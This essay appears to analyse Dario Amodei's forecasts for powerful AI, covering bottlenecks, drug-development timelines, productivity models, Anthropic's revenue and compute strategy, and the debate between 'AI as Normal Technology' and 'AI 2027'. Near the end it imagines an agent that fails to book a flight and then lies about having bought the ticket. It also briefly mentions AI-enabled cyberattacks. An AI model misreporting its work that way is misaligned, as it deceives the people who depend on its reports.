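The marginal return to labour, land or capital is the extra output from one more unit of it, and this depends on the other inputs. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes to treat intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Once intelligence is plentiful, something else becomes the limit. He suggests five candidates:

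1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
2. Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same problem.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
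4. Human constraints. These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Chaos is the clearest example of how returns to intelligence can shrink. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

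Physical law is the only absolute limit. Amodei expects most of the others to hold AI back heavily at first and less later, as it finds ways around them. It might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, speed up the construction of a larger accelerator or help to improve the trial system.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's best-known estimate is that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The estimate assumes that AI does nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out.

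His argument starts from a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. He thinks roughly one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
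- Many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.
- Many came from small projects that few people thought promising, so money was not the main limit.

Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

The step from discoveries to overall progress is weaker. If these discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often while the other half continues at its current pace, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of progress take 9 to 18 years. A tenfold pace requires nearly all other progress to speed up as well. Amodei's view that everything else mostly follows from these discoveries is a guess based on his own experience as a biologist.

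Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time. If a century of progress includes a chain of 20 experiments, each of which needs the previous result and takes at least six months, the chain will last at least ten years however clever the researchers are. Finishing it in one year would leave 18 days for each experiment, which is too short for most work with animals. Running more chains side by side would produce more results in the same ten years, which is why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

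Some of his specific predictions go further than his own estimate. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and that AI might cut deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. He also predicts that the human lifespan will double but concedes that nobody could confirm this within ten years.

### One drug from start to finish

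"How to improve R&D productivity" (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical durations for each stage of drug development. The last column is an assessment of what a system with Amodei's six properties could change.

| Stage | Typical duration | What powerful AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the chosen target | 1 year | Most of it |
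| Turning it into a drug candidate | 3.5 years | Much of it, by making and testing fewer compounds |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 year | Little, since the animals have to live through the dosing |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly safety, in a few dozen people | 1.5 years | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 trial, first evidence that it works, in up to a few hundred patients | 2.5 years | Recruitment |
| Phase 3 trial, proof, often in thousands of patients | 2.5 years | Recruitment, and the number of patients if the drug works very well |
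| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 years | Preparing documents, and the review if the regulator allows it |

The stages total 13.5 years. If AI completed the first two instantly, 9 years would remain, so a drug that AI designed on its first day would arrive near the end of Amodei's 5-to-10-year period. Manufacturing can add to the delay. Companies normally work out how to produce a drug during the trials, but a new factory for biological drugs takes several years to build.

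AI could do more by choosing better drugs. On the Eli Lilly figures, 54% of drugs pass Phase 1, 34% of those pass Phase 2, 70% of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 91% of the drugs that pass all three. Only 12% of the drugs that enter trials therefore reach patients. If AI raised the success rate in Phase 2 to 70%, the overall rate would double to 24%, even if no trial became shorter.

Better drugs can also make trials shorter. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that extend life by a few months. The statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

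patients per group = 16 / d²

where d is the effect divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25.

But a strong effect does not reduce the number of patients needed to find rare harms. About 3,000 people have to take a drug for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. Some harms also take years to appear. Amodei expects a drug that works very well to take about one year from start to finish. This is conceivable for an infection or a fast-growing cancer, but much less so for a drug against ageing or dementia, unless scientists find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome. Proving that the sign is reliable also takes years of human data.

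### What the COVID and polio vaccines show

Amodei uses the COVID vaccines as his example of fast approval. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, the large trial began in July, and the US regulator, the FDA, authorised it for emergency use in December. Amodei's nine months fits the period from the first injection to the authorisation.

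An AI that could design a Covid vaccine instantly would have saved only two days of the eleven months of development. AI might have helped more with the many years of earlier research into coronaviruses and mRNA that the design relied on, but it could not have made trial volunteers catch the virus sooner. Pfizer's vaccine trial had about 43,000 participants, and its final result rested on 170 infections, eight of them among the vaccinated. The trial would have lasted longer if the virus had been rarer.

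Amodei thinks approval of the Covid vaccine should arguably have taken about two months. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after the second, which adds up to almost three months. To approve it in two, society would have had to accept weaker evidence or let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. People would have to decide whether to make such a change, even if AI could produce arguments for it.

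Distribution adds further delay after approval. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the Covid vaccine to everyone. That understates the time it took, since at the end of 2021 only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

He chose polio as the hardest case, saying that people have had a vaccine for 50 years and are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote corners of Africa. The delay is actually more than 70 years, since the Salk vaccine dates from 1955, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *The Legacy of the Polio Vaccine*. An independent commission declared Africa free of wild polio in 2020, as Slashdot's *Africa Declared Free of Wild Polio in 'Milestone'* reports, though outbreaks of strains descended from the live vaccine have continued there. The wild virus remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

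The correct history supports his point about limits. In CSIS's *Innovation for Eradication*, an official of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recalls that a hundred countries eliminated the virus quite readily with the basic methods. Vaccination cut cases by more than 99%. The campaign then ran into problems with the vaccine and with reaching people who were always on the move or neglected by their governments. A better vaccine would solve the first problem, but war or local distrust would still keep some people from being vaccinated. Most of the benefit, however, came long before the last case.

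Amodei allows for this by guessing that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He notes that medicine has an unusually good record of adoption, because people generally use a drug once it exists. If so, AI will spread more slowly than it does in medicine in industries where customers have to reorganise their work before they benefit.

### Hulten's theorem and the low estimate

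To get from single tasks to the whole economy, economists often use a result named after Charles Hulten:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If cleaning makes up 2% of all costs and its cost halves, total costs fall by 1%, so the economy can produce about 1% more with the same resources. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

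Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, applied this to AI in an April 2024 draft. He started from a study estimating that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. Another study suggested that companies could profitably automate 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with writers and customer-service staff, AI saved 27% of labour costs on average. Labour is about 57% of the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a saving of 0.71% across the economy.

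Acemoglu's estimated gain is for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year, as Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses. The post describes a gain of 0.71 percentage points as plausible. If that is an annual figure, it is ten times Acemoglu's. He reduced his estimate to less than 0.55% because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), uses the same method and has slightly lower figures.

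Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years already looks too low. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output per hour by up to 1.3% by mid-2025, which equals a productivity gain of about 0.7% if labour is 57% of costs. The 1.3% relies on workers' own reports, but Acemoglu's inputs describe the chatbots of 2023, and AI has improved enormously since then. He also leaves out new science, the main benefit Amodei expects.

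### The same theorem with powerful AI

Other inputs give a much larger gain. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found in "How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?" (2020) that jobs which can be done entirely from home account for 46% of American wages. Labour income, including wages, makes up about 60% of the economy, so such jobs account for roughly 28% of it. If powerful AI did all of this work for a fifth of the cost, Hulten's theorem would give a gain of 22%, about thirty times Acemoglu's figure. Spread over ten years, this would add 2% a year and double America's usual growth rate.

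But the theorem is exact only for small changes. For large ones, the gain depends on whether people can replace expensive things with cheap ones. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however cheap engines become, the gain is 1 / (1 − share × saving) − 1. If people buy so much more of whatever becomes cheap that its share of spending stays constant, the gain is (1 / (1 − saving))^share − 1.

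| Inputs | Hulten's theorem | Fixed proportions | Constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's (4.6% of the economy, 15.4% cheaper) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| All remote work, 80% cheaper | 22% | 28% | 56% |
| All remote work, 99% cheaper | 27% | 38% | 256% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for Acemoglu's inputs, but it matters more than anything else for powerful AI. A gain of 256% over ten years would mean growth of more than 13% a year. All these figures assume that everyone uses the AI and that the people it replaces find equally productive work elsewhere. If either adoption or finding that work takes thirty years, the same gain will be spread over thirty years.

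### Weak links and machines that build machines

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017) that the economy may be closer to fixed proportions, where more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. In their view, growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Economists call this the weak-link argument, and it extends Amdahl's law from a laboratory to the whole economy.

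Farming is the standard example of a sector whose share of the economy shrank as it became more productive. American farms employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% today, because machines and better crops let fewer people grow the food. Food became cheap, people spent their money on other things, and farming fell to about 1% of GDP. Doubling its productivity now would add at most about 1% to national output. If AI makes legal advice and software almost free, their share could shrink in the same way, and living standards would then depend on the cost of housing, nursing and electricity. If remote work and other inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, even free remote work would raise output by only 38%.

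Other growth models give AI a much larger role. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI combines models of how computing power improves AI, which tasks AI then automates, and how the economy grows when people decide how much to invest. More output pays for more chips, which do more work and research and so raise output again. The model includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding very fast.

A much simpler calculation shows why replacing nearly all labour changes the result. An economy cannot produce more workers by investing, but it can produce more machines. If machines did all the work, then

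growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Suppose people invest 30% of output in new machines, and 10% of machines wear out each year. If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 5% a year. If it produces one dollar, the economy grows by 20%, and if it produces two dollars, by 50%. This calculation assumes that machines do all the work. If some essential task still needs people, growth is slower until the economy can do without them.

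*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei expects growth of about 10% to 20% a year. Over ten years, that would make the economy 2.6 to 6.2 times as large. With fixed proportions, AI would have to do between 61% and 84% of the economy's work at no cost, and remote work is only 28%. His forecast therefore requires a lot of substitution towards cheap goods, new science that makes physical work more productive, or robots. He expects robots to follow powerful AI within a year or two. The first capable ones may arrive that soon, but factories would need much longer to build enough to replace a large part of the physical workforce.

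Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because economies involve more human constraints. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and only the ten-year figure is close to China's level.

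### Whether Amodei is too cautious

Some economists expect slower progress than Amodei does, because they think human failings, institutions and laws are stronger constraints than he assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* takes this view. People who expect AI to become far more capable think instead that he predicts too little impact. According to the review of his interview with Patel, his predictions about impact "do not square with his predictions on capabilities".

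Their main argument is that AI would not stop improving once it matched the best people. For most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years, the world would have systems much smarter, faster and more numerous than the ones he describes. They could put more thought into a single bottleneck than humanity has ever spent on any subject, so it would be surprising if they found no way around it. They might design robots that run laboratories day and night, or much better computers and power plants to run more AI. Such tools could shorten the experiments that Amodei treats as a fixed delay. He already expects AI to invent new tools for biology, and it is not obvious why it would not do the same in other fields.

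Amodei thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because each gain in intelligence brings a smaller benefit. Making a system ten times as smart, for example, would not make the cells in an experiment grow faster. He also thinks the pace he forecasts is close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, and that an AI that shared human values would not break laws or harm people to go faster.

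His reply is convincing for some limits. More intelligence does little to predict chaotic systems, and it cannot show what a drug does to people over twenty years until some of those years have passed. His reply is much less convincing for experiments that a better method could replace, since he expects AI to find such methods. For instance, once researchers had checked a laboratory model of the human liver against enough real patients, it might prevent thousands of failed trials of later drugs. The first drugs would still take years, but later ones could be developed much faster.

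Human constraints, unlike the others, depend on what people allow. In 2020 governments paid for vaccine factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as they came in. Both steps saved months without requiring any new science. The public would probably demand the same urgency if powerful AI offered a cure for a common cancer, but probably not if it offered a drug that promised slightly better sleep.

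## Where the two views conflict and where both can be true

Powerful AI could exist in 2027 and the economy could still take decades to change, because inventing such a system and adopting it are different events.

The length of that delay strongly affects how fast the economy grows. Suppose AI did all remote work for a fifth of its present cost, and this eventually raised output by 56%. If the gain came over five years, it would add about 9 percentage points a year to economic growth, a pace no rich country has ever sustained. Over thirty years, the same gain would add about 1.5 points a year, which would be a strong boom but not unprecedented.

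Amodei and his critics disagree about how long the delay will be, whether AI can shorten it, and whether some of AI's effects can occur before adoption.

### Two exponentials

Amodei told Patel that he sees two fast exponentials, one in the capability of the models and another, which follows from it, in their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

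His evidence was that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. The company's prospectus later confirmed the pattern, with booked revenue growing twelvefold from 2024 to 2025.

Growth like this cannot last long. At this rate, $10 billion a year would become $100 trillion in four years, nearly the output of the whole world. But Amodei's prediction that the industry will earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030 needs only much slower growth. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year. If that grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029.

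Either exponential can raise revenue, though, so revenue figures don't separate the two. A customer may spend more because its staff have learned to use a model or because a new model can do more.

Amodei also uses programming to predict what will happen in other fields. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he told the host, Stripe co-founder John Collison, that code was "an early indicator" and that other work was on the same exponential but moving more slowly. Collison pointed out that engineers are used to adopting new tools and argue passionately about which are best. Neither is likely to be true of a hospital's billing department, so programming may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread there.

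### What Anthropic's spending reveals

Amodei's plans for buying compute show the financial risk of acting on his forecast. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion. If revenue grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, which would justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. But if Anthropic committed to that much compute and revenue grew only fivefold a year, revenue would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill, and the company would go bankrupt.

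The results for 2026 show why he was cautious. Annualised revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion, well above the roughly $42 billion that tenfold annual growth would have produced by the middle of that quarter. But revenue had grown by 47% since the second quarter, which is equivalent to only 4.7-fold growth a year. At that rate, annualised revenue would be about $570 billion at the end of 2027, which would still be too little to save a company that owed $1 trillion.

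A huge data centre pays off only if the technology and the revenue both arrive on time, so Amodei's caution does not show that he is surer of the technology than of the revenue. In one of his examples of bankruptcy, the cause is a technical delay, with the country of geniuses arriving in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

A simplified example Amodei gave Patel allows a rough check of whether his spending fits his forecast. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve customers and earns $150 billion. An extra dollar of compute, divided in the same way, brings in $1.50 if customers want it and nothing if they don't, so it is worth buying only if the chance of enough demand is above two thirds. Amodei gave a 50% chance that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years, which is below that threshold even before allowing for slow adoption. The calculation ignores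 the research a company could do on idle chips, but it suggests that his spending fits his stated odds quite well and does not fit a belief that powerful AI will almost certainly arrive by 2027 and sell immediately.

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's $50 billion plan for American data centres with the $200 billion that Amazon intended to spend in 2026 alone. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of not understanding the risks they were taking. But Amazon has income from retail and cloud services, so it could survive a mistake that would bankrupt Anthropic.

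In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz objects that a company with too much compute fails only if it cannot resell the compute for at least what it paid. That would be a danger if demand for AI fell short of everyone's expectations at once, because many companies would then be trying to sell. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei sounds more confident than his business decisions suggest he is.

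Patel's objection is harder to answer. He said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses, because if JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire them, they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that nobody could produce that much compute, that the gain from spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would be limited, and that buying a year too early would still be fatal to the company. These are good reasons not to buy that much compute, but they don't explain why geniuses who can run a business would have to wait for slow customers. In his second exponential, Amodei partly assumes that powerful AI will be a product that other firms have to decide to buy.

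### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion when a model can't do the work. He called this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. In his view, AI should be easier to adopt than a person is to hire. It can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. Using AI also avoids the risk of hiring a bad worker, because every copy of a tested model is the same. Yet firms hire people all the time and pay them more than $50 trillion a year worldwide. If they are slow to use AI, it probably lacks something that people have.

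Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. A developer at a large company can install it as easily as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. At the large company, lawyers have to approve the contract, and the product has to pass security and compliance checks. Executives have to be persuaded that it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain it to the managers below them and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Some companies were skipping parts of their usual purchasing process, but adoption still took time.

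Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out the support that already exists for employing people. Firms have standard contracts, managers and insurance, and can rely on decades of case law about who is responsible for an employee's mistake. An insurance office has none of this for its first AI agent, so adopting one may be harder than hiring a fortieth clerk, even if the agent does the work equally well.

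But Amodei's examples explain delays of months, or perhaps a year or two. They cannot explain why a firm that approved Claude Code long ago still needs people for most of its work. The reason must be either that the models lack some abilities or that the firm needs much deeper changes, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. This seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor, but it could also support Patel. Firms do not usually have to reorganise for a new human employee, so the need to reorganise for AI may reflect its current limitations.

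### How to tell the explanations apart

Some observations would favour one explanation over the other:

| Observation | If AI lacks abilities | If organisations are slow |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and large firms use the same model for the same work | Both stop at the same tasks | Start-ups go much further, and large firms follow later |
| A firm has finished its legal and security checks | Use grows mainly when a better model comes out | Use keeps growing between releases |
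| Companies stop releasing better models | Use soon levels off | Use and output rise for years |
| AI gets a finished brief and all the files | It still fails often | It nearly always succeeds |

The most important thing to know about start-ups is which tasks they still give to people. If new firms with no old software or purchasing department keep hiring people for sales, accounts and customer support, slow institutions are a poor explanation for the slow adoption of AI. Census figures cannot settle this, because most small firms are not technology start-ups and the survey does not match firms by task or model.

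Anthropic is a useful case because it needs no persuading to use Claude. Amodei said in February that the company had 2,500 people. Some may do work that would stay with people for legal or other reasons, but a company under such commercial pressure would be unlikely to employ so many if its own product could replace them. This fits his view that powerful AI did not exist yet.

The Remote Labor Index is close to the last test in the table, because the AI gets the client's brief and files and doesn't need a purchasing department's approval. The best model still failed on 59% of the projects in November. For this kind of work, a lack of ability clearly explains much of the slow adoption. Slow learning better explains the differences in AI use between people in the same occupation.

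Mowshowitz thinks that if AI progress paused at the models of early 2026 and people had ten years to adapt to them, they would automate most of the tasks in today's digital office jobs. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) similarly argues that most firms are nowhere near using all the AI capabilities they already have. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 88% of organisations reported using AI somewhere, but fewer than 10% used AI agents in almost every business function.

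The newspaper's other evidence is weaker. In METR's early trial, AI slowed programmers down, which the newspaper blames on organisational bottlenecks. But the programmers were not waiting on a legal department, so the slowdown suggests a problem with the models or with the programmers' skill in using them.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to be a test. Spending data might help because they cover the time between releases. According to Big Technology, the payments company Ramp found that business spending on AI tokens did not grow in August or September. Two flat months don't show that firms had run out of uses for AI, especially as Anthropic was cutting prices at the time.

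### Whether better AI removes the barriers

Even if slow organisations explain most of the delay today, better AI might shorten it. Amodei gave the example of a firm that can't use AI fully until an old program that checks software before release is rewritten. He said the model can rewrite it, but somebody has to tell it to. A more capable agent might notice the problem and fix it without instructions.

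Narayanan and Kapoor reject this as a general solution. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that earlier technology has already sped up many of the steps that AI can do, so these steps rarely hold up the work. Delays often come from regulation or other outside limits. They add that in competitive fields such as law, higher productivity can lead to an arms race. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many pages, the judge has more to read and the case may end no sooner.

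This is a good argument about lawsuits, but not about barriers that skilled work can remove. The two views therefore conflict over how much of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled work and how much comes from permissions, such as a medical licence, that AI cannot give itself. Nobody has measured these shares across the economy.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they adopt. A technology could take fifty years to spread and still change human life more than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still predict slow adoption, but it weakens the argument that AI is normal because it spreads slowly.

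### Effects that need few users

Some effects of AI do not depend on wide adoption. A laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research even if the rest of the economy does not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers still need things from outside the laboratory, such as data from real use. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. That is far from full automation, but it did not depend on customers who are slow to adopt AI.

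Cyber security is the clearest exception to the diffusion-lag view. One group with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations that have never used AI. Slow adoption increases the harm, because the defenders have to install new software while the attacker needs only one working system. The encryption warning of late 2026 may be an example. If AI revealed the weakness, as thezvi suggests, a discovery by a few people forced millions of others to change their systems.

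Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an attack is also a use of AI, which fits their premise that harm comes from use. But an attack needs only one user, so slow adoption, like the decades factories took to adopt electricity, doesn't protect against it.

Mathematical progress also doesn't require many people to use AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic then cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If specialists confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, the theorem is true whether or not any company buys Claude. Its economic value could still take decades to appear, if it ever does.

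### Whether superintelligence makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers an alternative to treating AI as a potential superintelligence, an idea they consider either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so a mouse, a person and a future AI cannot be placed on a single scale. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people gain by using tools, including AI. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

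They also argue that people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks, because chance determines much of the result. They base their predictions about forecasting and persuasion on this reasoning, which Second Thoughts quotes. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, someone who always says 60% will average 0.22, while someone who always says 70% will average 0.21, which even a more intelligent forecaster can't improve on without new information.

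But nobody knows how much of the world is random in this way. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Until then, the remaining error could easily have looked irreducible. The critic also objects that using "people with AI" as the unit of comparison makes the claim true by definition, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. The objection is right, and we learn little from the comparison once the people contribute nothing, as happened in chess.

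The claim that intelligence has many dimensions weakens the forecast less than it seems to, because a system that beats every person on every dimension is more capable however the dimensions are weighted. If the system is better on some and worse on others, as in 2026, whether it is more capable does depend on the weights. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) makes the more practical objection that such terms distort how people understand computer systems and so lead to bad policy.

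Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on whether "superintelligence" means anything, because he defines powerful AI by a list of abilities that people can check one at a time. The dispute over the term matters more for what would come after powerful AI, since people who expect AI to overcome nearly every obstacle are usually imagining something well beyond the best humans.

### Whether a middle position can hold

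Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing their view with that of *AI 2027*. They say both are coherent worldviews with very different accounts of cause and effect, and that combining them risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong.

Amodei combines the two views. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will soon become extremely capable and help build its successors, and he agrees. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he also expects laws, habits and physical processes to slow its effects. These beliefs are compatible because a system that is better than any biologist would still have to wait for a clinical trial, and a perfect contract it wrote could still wait months for a purchasing committee to read it.

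The two views are harder to combine over a long period. If millions of AI copies worked on the obstacles to their own use, fewer of the obstacles that skilled work can remove would remain each year. A lag of one to five years, as Amodei expects, is easy to defend, but a lag of thirty years would require most of the obstacles to be ones AI cannot remove or people choose to keep. So the warning applies much more to someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 and a normal economy in 2050 than to Amodei.

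Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can accept their argument about the economy without accepting their argument about safety, because the two have little in common.

### The joint statement

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement by proponents of both views, published in November 2025 after a workshop where participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within ten years, it will not be a normal technology.

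This makes the dispute much narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the world would absorb strong AGI as slowly as it absorbed electricity. They doubt that such a system will come soon. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and says that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. That leaves out the conflict over how AI would get there:

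| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| How would it develop? | Through slow feedback from real use | Rapidly, once AI automates AI research |
| What do high benchmark scores mean? | Little about how easily AI can replace workers | Some are important evidence about automating AI research |
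| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Probably much later than ten years | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten |

All of the authors thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the puzzle game series ARC-AGI. Progress since then has been at least that fast. ARC Prize Foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing its context. But none of the authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They imagine an agent that gets lost on the airline's website and then lies about having bought the ticket.

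They also expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 already put the expectation about science in doubt. People chose many of the problems and helped with some of the proofs, so it may still be true that AI can't make discoveries independently, but probably not for long.

Amodei's dates are earlier than those of either side. Kapoor and colleagues thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Three months later, Amodei gave even odds for powerful AI by early 2028 or early 2029. Different definitions may explain some of this gap. Strong AGI has to learn and adapt as well as the best people, but Amodei thinks powerful AI might not need to learn on the job as people do. A system could therefore meet his definition but not theirs, and spread at a fairly normal pace.

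The authors agree more about policy than about dates. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that can follow what the laboratories are doing, and they say nobody should let today's AI control critical systems. They also agree that a secret, rapid rise in capability inside a laboratory would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data would probably slow such a rise, but they still signed the warning.
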